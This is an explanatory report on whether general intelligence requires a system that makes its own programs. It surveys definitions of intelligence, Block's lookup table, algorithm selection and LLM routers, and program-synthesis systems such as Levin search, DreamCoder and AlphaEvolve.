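# Whether general intelligence requires a system that selects and composes its own programs

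## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the capacity to do well at a very wide variety of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Some researchers hold that a system can have this capacity only if it makes its own programs, meaning that it chooses, combines or writes a procedure to suit each new problem.

Two imaginary game-playing systems illustrate the claim. The first contains ten programs, each written for a single game, and a switch that identifies the game and starts the matching program. It fails at an eleventh game, or plays it by the rules of an old one. The second system plays the same ten games equally well, so scores on those games would not distinguish the two. When given the eleventh game, it observes some play, infers the rules and builds a program for it. According to the claim, only the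 second system has what general intelligence requires.

François Chollet, the researcher who began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, makes the claim in the *Future of AI* chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. The chapter contrasts automatons, which carry out behavior fixed in advance, with intelligent agents, which adapt on the spot to situations that nobody foresaw. It denies that there is any "path from a collection of task-specific skills to general intelligence". Ruthenis's online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and treats generality as all-or-nothing. It says a system is generally intelligent only if it has a "heuristics generator", a component that quickly produces good rules of thumb for any environment. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone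 Dies*, instead describes generality as a matter of degree. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not play even checkers, whereas the algorithms behind AlphaGo, built for the board game Go, also played excellent chess and did well at Atari video games. The page acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality.

### Programs, interpreters and universal machines

A program is a structure of steps that a given machine can carry out. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) starts from a finite set of basic actions that a system can execute. Any structure of these actions is a program, and whatever the system holds but cannot execute is data. Whether something is a program or data therefore depends on the machine. A file of Python code is data to a processor chip, which executes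 only its built-in instructions, but it is a program to a Python interpreter, which is itself a program that reads other programs and carries out their steps. A pattern of connections in a neural network could also be a program, even though it isn't written code, provided that something carries it out step by step.

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. A universal Turing machine is an interpreter that takes a description of any Turing machine and its input, and produces the output that machine would produce. A language or device is Turing-complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can, given enough memory and time.

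A finite automaton is not Turing complete. It has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it cannot check whether a row of opening brackets of arbitrary length is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because it would need a separate state for every possible count. A discussion under the forum post *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* calls the step from such automata to Turing machines a "binary threshold", because machines above it support algorithms that machines below it cannot emulate. Ruthenis uses Turing completeness as an analogy for the sharp line around general intelligence.

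The analogy is limited because Turing completeness determines only which programs a machine could run, and something else has to find the right one. Almost any programming language is Turing-complete. A new laptop with a Python interpreter and no Python programs can, memory limits aside, compute anything computable, but it doesn't play any games. A comment on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* acknowledges that a universally capable system needs both Turing completeness, to describe new environments, and a separate algorithm that can use any such description.

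### Metaprogramming and self-programming

In ordinary software, metaprogramming means writing programs that treat other programs as data. A compiler translates code in one language into equivalent code in another. A script of a few lines can generate a program of a thousand lines. In Lisp or Python, a running program can inspect and alter its own code. None of this requires intelligence in the machine, because the compiler's designers fixed the translation rules beforehand, and whoever wrote the source code decided what the compiled program would do.

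In this report, "meta-program" is used broadly to mean a program whose inputs or outputs are other programs, which it selects, combines, writes or changes. Even the ten-game switch is a meta-program, since it selects, so requiring a generally intelligent system to be a meta-program rules out little. The dispute is over what the meta-program must be able to do. Selection means picking a task program (a program that handles one task) from an existing stock. Composition means joining existing programs or parts into a program that was not in the stock. Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program that meets a specification, often a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs.

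Writers on the subject do not always distinguish selecting a program from generating one. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, another forum essay, describes general intelligence in terms of "narrow optimisers", problem-solvers that each suit one kind of task. Its author admits to equivocating "between selection and generation" because selection is easier to specify formally, but expects such a system to use generation in practice. In theory, this makes no difference, because choosing the right program from a list of all possible programs gives the same result as writing it. But the distinction matters for real systems, because no physical machine stores that list.

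Self-programming is narrower than metaprogramming. Thórisson and colleagues call it self-programming when a system produces programs itself, following principles its designers supplied but working out the details at run time from its own experience. Run time is when the finished system is operating, rather than being built or trained. Given a goal and the actions it can perform, such a system arranges some of those actions into a program that it expects to reach the goal.

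Thórisson and colleagues distinguish three levels by how much of its own programming a system can create or change. At level one, the system builds programs only from the primitives, or basic operations, it started with. A game player might arrange "look at a square", "move a piece" and "repeat" into a strategy. At level two, it can also create new primitives, e.g., a single operation that finds every piece under threat, and use them in later programs. At level three, it can also change the principles by which it makes programs and primitives, which means altering or replacing some or all of the programs its designers gave it. The game player might replace its original method of searching for strategies. They reserve the word "meta-programming" for level three, although all three levels qualify in the broad sense.

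They also exclude compilers from self-programming, because the specification already contains everything the result will do, and robots whose behavior emerges from a set of triggers, because these leave no reusable program behind. More contentiously, they exclude learning that only adjusts the parameters of an existing program. Yet they include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and count the learned policy as the program. Many reinforcement learners improve their policies by adjusting parameters, so the boundary is less firm than it looks. They do not present self-programming as an advantage in itself. A system that can rewrite its own procedures has more ways to go wrong, and without good principles to guide it, it may well do worse than a conventional program.

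### Two ways to define general intelligence

General intelligence has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can change whether a system qualifies. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative AI already amounts to artificial general intelligence because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition applied, only one based on performance supported the claim, while the others, including one based on skill acquisition, did not. One person did the scoring, but the importance of the definition does not depend on the scores, because the definitions measure different quantities.

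Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by performance alone, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

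The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about one millionth. Deep Blue earns a high V in chess but little elsewhere, so its overall score is very low. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which action earned reward after which observation would score higher.

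Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no algorithm computes K for every case. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

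In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can produce any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from them. If programmers wrote all ten programs in the ten-game system, its skill is not evidence of intelligence in this sense, however well it plays.

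The definition by performance does not require a generally intelligent agent to make programs, or to do anything else in particular internally. Legg and Hutter's formula uses programs only to measure the complexity of environments, and it "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine really succeeded across a wide range of environments, its method would not matter to them.

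A large enough finite table can come as close as one likes to the score of any agent. The environments' weights add up to no more than 1, as do the rewards in any one environment, so very complex environments and the very distant future contribute a negligible amount to the score. Such a table would make no programs at run time, so high performance alone does not imply program-making. That conclusion needs a further premise about which machines can actually exist, such as a limit on their memory. With only two possible observations per step, a table that covers every sequence of 100 observations needs 2^100 entries, or about 10^30.

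Chollet's definition comes closer to a claim about mechanism, and in its formalism the system generates a "skill program" for each task, though Chollet calls this a conceptual device. But a system might acquire skill efficiently in more than one way. If general intelligence were defined as the ability to make programs, the claim would be true by definition, and no experiment could count for or against it.

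### Five questions within the claim

The claim runs together at least five questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some of them and no to others.

The claim's "requires" could mean a logical need or a practical one. A logical need would apply to every conceivable system, including one with a table of 10^30 entries. A practical need would apply only to systems with limited memory and time, whose designers cannot foresee every task. Thórisson and colleagues are wary of the word "necessary" altogether. The design features they discuss, such as whether a system can use one program as a step in another, come in degrees, and they prefer to describe them as enabling more or less generality.

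The claim's meaning also depends on whether a program must be explicit code or can be any reusable procedure. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares Alice, who memorizes the routes she needs in a new town, with Beth, who learns the map. Beth can put together a route to a shop she has never visited. That route is a series of steps she can carry out, so it is a program in the broad sense, even though it isn't written as code. If only explicit code counts, the claim sets a much stricter requirement, which humans may not meet.

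It also matters when the programs are made. In his textbook chapter, Chollet requires the system to make new programs at run time. To explain how a large language model could lack general intelligence, Ruthenis suggests that it is a tree of ready-made problem-solving modules with blanks to fill in. Given a sum with an invented variable name, the model would put the name into a blank and solve the sum. On this hypothesis, the training process made all of these programs before anyone used the model, and the finished model cannot make new ones.

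The program-maker itself may be fixed or able to change. At levels one and two of self-programming, the principles for making programs stay as the designers set them, and the system can revise them only at level three. Thórisson and colleagues point out that the regress must end somewhere, because some program must control the revisions. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, follows a single fixed rule.

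Finally, the program-maker may be part of the agent or outside it. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the researchers who created it, and distinguishes the process of creating the program from the program itself. If engineers write a program for the eleventh game and install it, the program-maker is outside the game player. Current AI agents are harder to classify. A language model may write code that a harness then runs. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Whether such an agent contains its own program-maker depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone, the model with its harness, or both together with the people who maintain them.

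## Switching among fixed programs

The ten-game system has to pick one of its ten programs whenever a game begins. The computer scientist John Rice formalized this kind of choice in 1976 as the algorithm selection problem. Selectors built on his model can outperform every individual program they choose from, so switching among fixed programs is a stronger method than the ten-game example suggests.

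### Rice's algorithm selection problem

Rice's model starts from a set of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem, such as its running time. The selector computes features of a problem, which are properties it can measure without solving the problem, and a rule maps those features to one algorithm. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* writes the features of a problem x as f(x) and the algorithm chosen by the rule S as S(f(x)). *Algorithm Selection*, a page by the research network COSEAL, adds a probability distribution over problems. The best rule is the one with the best average performance on problems from that distribution, even if it does badly on a few rare ones.

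Suppose a robot has three programs for getting out of mazes and a limit of 100 seconds per maze. The only feature is the share of squares that walls block. The running times, in seconds, are as follows:

| Maze | Squares blocked | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 15% | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 60% | 90 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 70% | 95 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 (locked exit) | 65% | fails | fails | fails |

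On the first four mazes, A averages 50 seconds, B about 46 and C 40, so C is the best choice if only one program can be installed. A selector that runs A when walls block less than 40% of the squares, and B otherwise, averages 7.5 seconds, or 8.5 if measuring the walls takes a second. The selector never uses C because C is never the fastest.

The exit of the fifth maze is locked, and the key is elsewhere in the maze. None of the three programs can deal with keys. The selector measures 65%, starts B and fails. A better selection rule would not help, because on any problem a selector can do no better than the best program it has.

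Even within that limit, perfect selection is not always possible. *Algorithm Selection for Search* reports a 2003 proof that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. If the stock can include any program, a perfect selector would have to determine which programs ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. A time limit removes that difficulty in practice, though the selector still has to predict which program will be quickest.

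### A portfolio of solvers

One of the best-known successes of this approach is in solving satisfiability (SAT) problems. Solving a SAT problem means finding true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true, or proving that there are none. Many planning and scheduling problems translate into this form, and no single solver is fastest on all of them. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a selector that chooses among several existing solvers.

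For a mixed set of problems, SATzilla first runs two solvers for a few seconds each, which is enough to solve the easy ones. It then computes 48 features, such as the number of variables and the ratio of clauses (conditions that must all hold) to variables. For each solver, a statistical model fitted to past runs predicts the running time from these features. SATzilla starts the solver with the shortest predicted time and, if that solver crashes, tries the next. Because the predictions are imperfect, removing a solver from SATzilla's stock can improve the results.

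On the mixed set, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds of processor time, against 389 for the best single solver, and solved 20% more problems within the 20-minute limit. Versions of it won three gold medals at the field's 2007 competition, which had more than 30 entrants.

These averages exclude about 32% of the 4,811 problems that Xu and colleagues collected, because none of their seven solvers could solve them in time. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing selectors, since every selector with those solvers would fail on them, but a system that is supposed to be general cannot drop the problems it has no program for. SATzilla also depends on experts in the field to choose its features. A different kind of problem would require new features as well as new solvers.

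### Routers, mixtures of experts and Gato

Several companies now offer systems that select among language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. As of November 2026, Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* describes a router for developers. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), Cloudflare's Auto Router scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, then picks a model. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

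Routers have been less successful at raising accuracy. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with a pool of 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and some commercial routers did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The average scores, listed in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), were 48.8 for picking a model at random, 68.0 for the best single model and 71.9 for the best router. An oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model with the right answer if the pool contains one, would score 91.6.

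Part of the oracle's lead could be luck, since some model in a large pool may guess right. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) checked this by collecting ten answers to each of 5,000 questions from each of nine models and using each model's majority result. The oracle's accuracy stayed close to its original 82.7%, while the best router had reached 68.4%. The models therefore had different strengths, but the routers failed to pick the right one for each question. SAT formulas may be easier to route because measurements that take little computation predict which solver will be fast. It may be hard to predict which model will answer a question in ordinary English correctly without doing much of the work of answering it.

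A router also differs from the ten-game switch because it selects among language models that can each already handle many kinds of task. Most of the system's range therefore comes from the models rather than the routing.

A mixture-of-experts network does its routing inside a single model. Some of its layers contain several subnetworks, the experts, and a gate that scores them for each token (a word or part of a word). The layer's output is

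y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the input x, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. Large language models of this type usually set all but a few of the weights to zero and run only the remaining experts.

These experts are not separate task programs. SATzilla uses a mixture of two experts to predict running times. Xu and colleagues fixed both experts before training the gate, but they note that traditional mixtures train the experts too. Nobody assigns a task to an expert trained this way, and it may not learn one that a person would recognize. Mistral AI's Mixtral, a 2023 model with eight experts per layer, uses two of them for each token, and the company found no obvious division of the experts by subject. Each layer passes its output to the next, so the chosen experts act as steps in one long computation.

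Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, is a single network of about 1.2 billion weights (the numbers that training sets), with no separate switch for choosing between tasks. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato turns words, images and joint movements into one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. It uses the same weights for every task, and the context, which sometimes starts with a demonstration, determines which task it performs. It is hard to tell from Gato's scores whether those weights contain anything like 604 separate programs.

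Gato's range nevertheless came mostly from the tasks it was trained on. To test it on other tasks, DeepMind trained it further on demonstrations of them. The earlier training helped with some of these tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing. RoboCat, a successor for robot arms that DeepMind announced in 2023, could learn a new task from as few as 100 demonstrations, then practice it and add the results to its training data. This enlarges its stock of programs, but it requires further training and demonstrations that people supply.

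### Selecting and sequencing narrow optimisers

Some people in AI forum discussions suspect that general intelligence is little more than a good selector and sequencer of narrow optimisers. On this view, the general part of a mind analyses a problem, picks the narrow optimisers needed to solve it, and decides what order to run them in and how to connect their outputs. Because the optimisers run one after another, the system never needs enough computing power to run them all at once.

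The main evidence offered for this view is the human brain, which has inherited circuits for recognizing faces and navigating. Practice adds others, such as those for chess and typing. According to this argument, people get good at chess by developing circuits specialized for it, not by applying a general optimizer to the board.

A second argument appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind. If the real world were that irregular, a collection of specialists would be the best system possible. The usual reply is that the real world has a great deal of order, which a general method can exploit. The disagreement is therefore about how far skill in one domain carries over to another, which the theorems don't settle.

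The chess example also undermines the idea that selection is enough. Nobody is born with a circuit for chess, so something had to produce it. Supporters of the view accept this and describe the brain's general machinery as a procedure for generating narrow optimisers, which would mean that the brain makes programs as well as selecting them.

Running programs in sequence can be either selection or composition. SATzilla may run three solvers in a row, but this is selection because each starts on the same formula without using the others' results. During construction of a later version, software tried 288 combinations of quick solvers and time limits and kept the best, which is still a choice from a list.

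The locked maze requires a different kind of sequence. Suppose program B can find a path between any two squares as long as no locked door is in the way. The robot could run B from the entrance to the key, pick up the key, and run B again from there to the exit, solving a maze that a single run of B could not. If this plan was not already in the stock, the robot has gone beyond selection and composed a new program by using the result of one step as the starting point of another.

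A designer could try to replace composition with selection by storing every arrangement of programs in advance. Ten programs form 100 sequences of two and 100,000 sequences of five, which a computer could easily list, but 10^20 sequences of twenty. If a program can also repeat a step until some condition holds, a run can be any length, so no finite list of sequences covers every case. A system that builds arrangements as it needs them doesn't have to store them all, but it has to search for the useful ones.

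### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's lookup table is an extreme case of storing responses in advance. He designed it as an objection to the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far.

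A smaller version stores a tree, with one reply to each remark the judge might make and a new set of branches below each reply. Either machine would converse sensibly for an hour. Block concludes that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

Such a table becomes impossibly large within a few lines of conversation. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If the judge may type any of them, the table needs 10^30 replies for the judge's first remark, 10^60 for the second and 10^120 for the fourth, when the judge has typed only 80 words. Physicists have estimated that the observable universe could hold about 10^120 bits of information.

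Other assumptions change the numbers but not the outcome. Block guesses that only 10^15 of Miller's sentences make sense, and arrives at 10^1500 conversations for an hour-long test of 100 sentences. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 85 words at a time, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000. That gives more than 10^367 possible remarks per turn, and more than 10^17,000 positions over fifty exchanges. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time signals take to travel to and from storage. In a blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he estimates that such a machine could pass a test of at most a few seconds.

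Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. Block's machine counts against the claim that general intelligence logically requires program-making, as does the table that could nearly match any agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It doesn't count against the claim that general intelligence requires program-making in practice, because nobody could build the machine.

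One way to save the logical version is to make efficiency part of the definition. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that adding this condition concedes his point, because the definition then covers how a system works inside as well as what it does. He also doubts that people would meet a strict version of the condition, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful.

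McDermott disputes that the table has the intelligence of a toaster. If scientists had a program that modeled a human mind, other software could automatically convert it into a table with the same replies. He argues that this table would be an optimized version of the program, and that one should grant it whatever mental states one grants the program. Even if he is right, the work of producing the replies would still have to be done, when the table is constructed rather than at run time.

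The machine is limited by what its builders can foresee, as well as by storage. Block considers a judge who asks about the latest events in the Middle East, which nobody could have recorded beforehand. He suggests that the machine could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or that the programmers could update it periodically, which would require more work from them. An unfamiliar game need not cause the same problem. If the judge explains the rules, a complete tree already has a branch for that explanation, with sensible replies below it, but the builders can store a correct reply only if they can work it out in advance.

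The table cannot be built, but this does not prove that a practical system must make new programs. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines a person who cannot add but is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum using a book. Book A gives the sum for every possible list, so it needs 10^200 entries. Book B has four short procedures and a table of the 100 sums of two single digits. The first procedure looks up a sum in the table. The second does this three times to add a digit to a three-digit number. The third repeats that for the twenty digits in a column, and the fourth works through the ten columns and carries. Following these procedures takes 600 lookups in the small table and gives the same answers as Book A.

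Book B is also a fixed program. Its author wrote it beforehand, and the person who follows it invents no procedure, yet it covers 10^200 cases that nobody listed. A stock of such programs could cover an enormous range of foreseeable tasks with little effort. A task that no program in the stock was written for is harder to handle. Book B contains no procedure for multiplication, but someone who needs seven times a number can write the number down seven times, fill the other thirteen places with zeros, and follow the book.

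## Combining parts into new programs

A person following Book B has to notice without help that they can also use its addition procedures to multiply. Program synthesis automates this kind of discovery by searching through arrangements of simple operations.

### How program synthesis works

A synthesizer needs a specification, a set of primitives, a way of generating candidate programs, a way of checking them and a rule for stopping. Suppose the specification is two examples, in which 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 10. The primitives are "add 1", "double" and "square", and a program applies one or more of them in a row. The simplest generator lists the shortest programs first. None of the three one-step programs turns 2 into 5, but two of the nine two-step programs do, "double, then add 1" and "square, then add 1". When the synthesizer tries both on 3, the first gives 7 and the second gives 10, so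 the search stops with the second, which matches both examples.

If the specification had contained only the example of 2 and 5, it would not have shown which of those two programs was right. More examples rule out more wrong programs, but no finite number rules out all of them. Synthesizers therefore usually choose the shortest program that fits, applying Occam's razor as Legg and Hutter do.

A specification can also be a condition (for example, that the output contains the same numbers as the input in ascending order) or a score to maximize. With a score, there is often no way to tell whether a better program exists, so the search ends when time or money runs out.

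The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 20 primitives, there are 20^6 = 64,000,000 programs of six calls, and a computer that tests a million programs per second needs about a minute to try them all. There are about 4 × 10^15 programs of twelve calls, which would take the same computer 130 years to test.

A library stores subroutines that later programs can call, which shortens the search. Suppose the right six-call program consists of two three-call pieces, and the library contains both. The program is then only two calls long, and the synthesizer picks each call from 22 items, so there are 22^2 = 484 possible two-call programs.

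The synthesizer still has to find the two pieces. If each piece solves an easier task by itself, and those tasks come first, the synthesizer can find each piece among the 8,000 three-call programs. The whole job then takes fewer than 17,000 attempts instead of up to 64 million.

Library entries can also slow the search, because each one adds an option at every step. After the two additions, a six-call program that uses neither of them is one of 113 million rather than 64 million. With 100 unhelpful additions, it would be one of 3 trillion. A synthesizer that stored every program it wrote would soon search more slowly than one with no library, so a synthesizer has to choose which programs to keep.

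### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search method that is, in a certain sense, the fastest possible for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces it with a choice between two algorithms. In the first maze of the earlier example, program A takes 5 seconds and program B takes 80. Even if nobody knows which is faster, a computer can simulate both at half speed and find a route in 10 seconds, twice as long as program A takes alone.

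Levin search does this with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the computer's time. A program of length l bits gets a share proportional to 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves it. If a solution p has length l(p) and takes time t to run and check, the search finds it in a time of the order of

2^l(p) · t

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer, which runs one program at a time. The search doubles its time budget after each round. In a round with budget T, it runs every program of up to log₂ T bits, shortest first, and stops each one when it has used its share of the budget. This limits the time spent on programs that never finish, without having to identify them beforehand. Starting again in each round also wastes fairly little time, since the last round takes about half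 of the total.

Levin search has optimal running time, up to a constant factor. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* explains that if the best program for a class of problems needs f(k) steps to solve a problem of size k, Levin search needs at most a constant multiple of f(k) steps, and the constant does not depend on k.

The constant is about 2^l(p). If a solution takes one second to run and check, the search needs about 17 minutes when the solution is 10 bits long and 36 million years when it is 50 bits long. At 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, it needs roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster could handle programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

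A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and prior knowledge can be built into that language. A solution that takes 100 bits in a bare-bones language might take 10 in one that already has the right primitives. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the first practical versions of Levin search relied on a carefully chosen language, training problems of increasing complexity, and something like a library of subroutines saved from earlier problems.

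They also needed a quick way to check answers. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that an arbitrary program can output anything, so the search has to check every output and is only effective if checking is fast.

### DreamCoder and library learning

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe DreamCoder, a system that builds its own library of functions and learns how to search with it. They estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of likely options at each step. A library reduces the depth but increases the breadth. To reduce the breadth, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need.

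The system repeats a cycle of three phases. While "awake", it attempts a set of tasks, trying the programs the network considers most probable first. It keeps up to five of the best solutions to each task.

In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for pieces of code that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to the library. It measures usefulness by compression, choosing the library L that minimizes

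length of L + total length of the solutions when rewritten with L

Storing a three-call piece takes roughly three calls, and each use of it saves two, so the piece is worth storing if the solutions use it at least twice. The common piece is often hidden. DreamCoder's first programs for doubling every number in a list and for subtracting one from every number were correct but clumsy. Rewriting them exposed a shared operation, known to programmers as "map", that applies any given function to each item of a list. There were about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs, which the system represents compactly instead of listing one by one.

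In the "dreaming" phase, DreamCoder trains the network. DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 real tasks, which is too few, so it also assembles random programs from its library, turns what they do into new tasks and solves them. As the library improves, the invented tasks become more varied and more like the real ones.

DreamCoder's library made it practical to search for a program that sorts a list of numbers. DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, and then used that one to build a function that finds the nth largest. With these functions in the library, it found a sorting program of five calls in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

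Ellis and colleagues applied the system to eight domains:

- processing lists
- editing text
- drawing pictures with a simulated pen
- building towers of toy blocks
- describing patterns in text, such as phone numbers
- fitting formulas to curves
- finding physical laws
- writing basic recursive programs, which call themselves

Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition within ten minutes. After learning, it solved 79.6%. Given the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. The competition provided hand-made primitives for each problem, but DreamCoder used a single library it had learned. In physics, it learned 93% of 60 laws and identities from numerical examples, after working out the basics of vector algebra.

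To find out which parts of the system mattered, Ellis and colleagues tested versions without the library learning or without the network, and one that stored whole solutions instead of looking for common pieces. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. The difference was especially clear in drawing and tower building, where it solved nearly 100% and no alternative solved more than 60%. Storing whole solutions is close to what the ten-game system does, except that the stock of programs grows. The result suggests that composing programs from parts works better than collecting finished ones, at least for tasks whose solutions have parts in common.

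People still chose the training tasks and the starting primitives, and adapted the network to the domain. DreamCoder learns a separate library for each domain, and the experiments never required it to identify which domain a new task belonged to. In the terms of Thórisson and colleagues, it is at level two of self-programming, because it creates new primitives but its own three-phase cycle stays fixed.

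### Language models and AlphaEvolve

Large language models changed program search because they have learned from vast amounts of human-written code. They can propose whole programs in ordinary languages such as Python, which come with large libraries. A proposed program may be wrong, but it is usually relevant to the task, unlike most programs in a systematic list.

If a model writes a correct program once in every thousand attempts, the search has to test about a thousand candidates. Levin search would be slowed by about the same factor in finding a program of only 10 bits, whereas the model's program could fill several pages. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note that although calling a language model usually takes far more computation than testing a candidate, the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer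 candidates.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user provides a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

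1. It draws a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
2. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the edits and runs the evaluator on the result. It can begin with easy tests, so that bad programs drop out before the expensive ones.
4. It stores the new program and its scores. The database favors high scores but also preserves variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

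The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The search does not change their weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar method on a problem about grids of ones and zeros. It contrasts this fixed-weight approach with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem.

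For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve writes programs that themselves search for solutions. Suppose the task is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each candidate program receives the best arrangement so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Its score is the sum of the radii in the best arrangement it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus produce a program that quickly tests millions of arrangements. The final arrangement often comes from a series of different programs, with early ones making large improvements and later ones making fine adjustments.

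AlphaEvolve's most famous early result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or square grids of numbers. The textbook method uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method that uses 48 but requires complex numbers. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the additions and other operations to 204.

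Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule the system found recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up an important operation in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

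AlphaEvolve's range of uses has since grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut one kind of error in DNA analysis by 30% and, in work on power grids, raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced the system's general release to Google Cloud customers in July.

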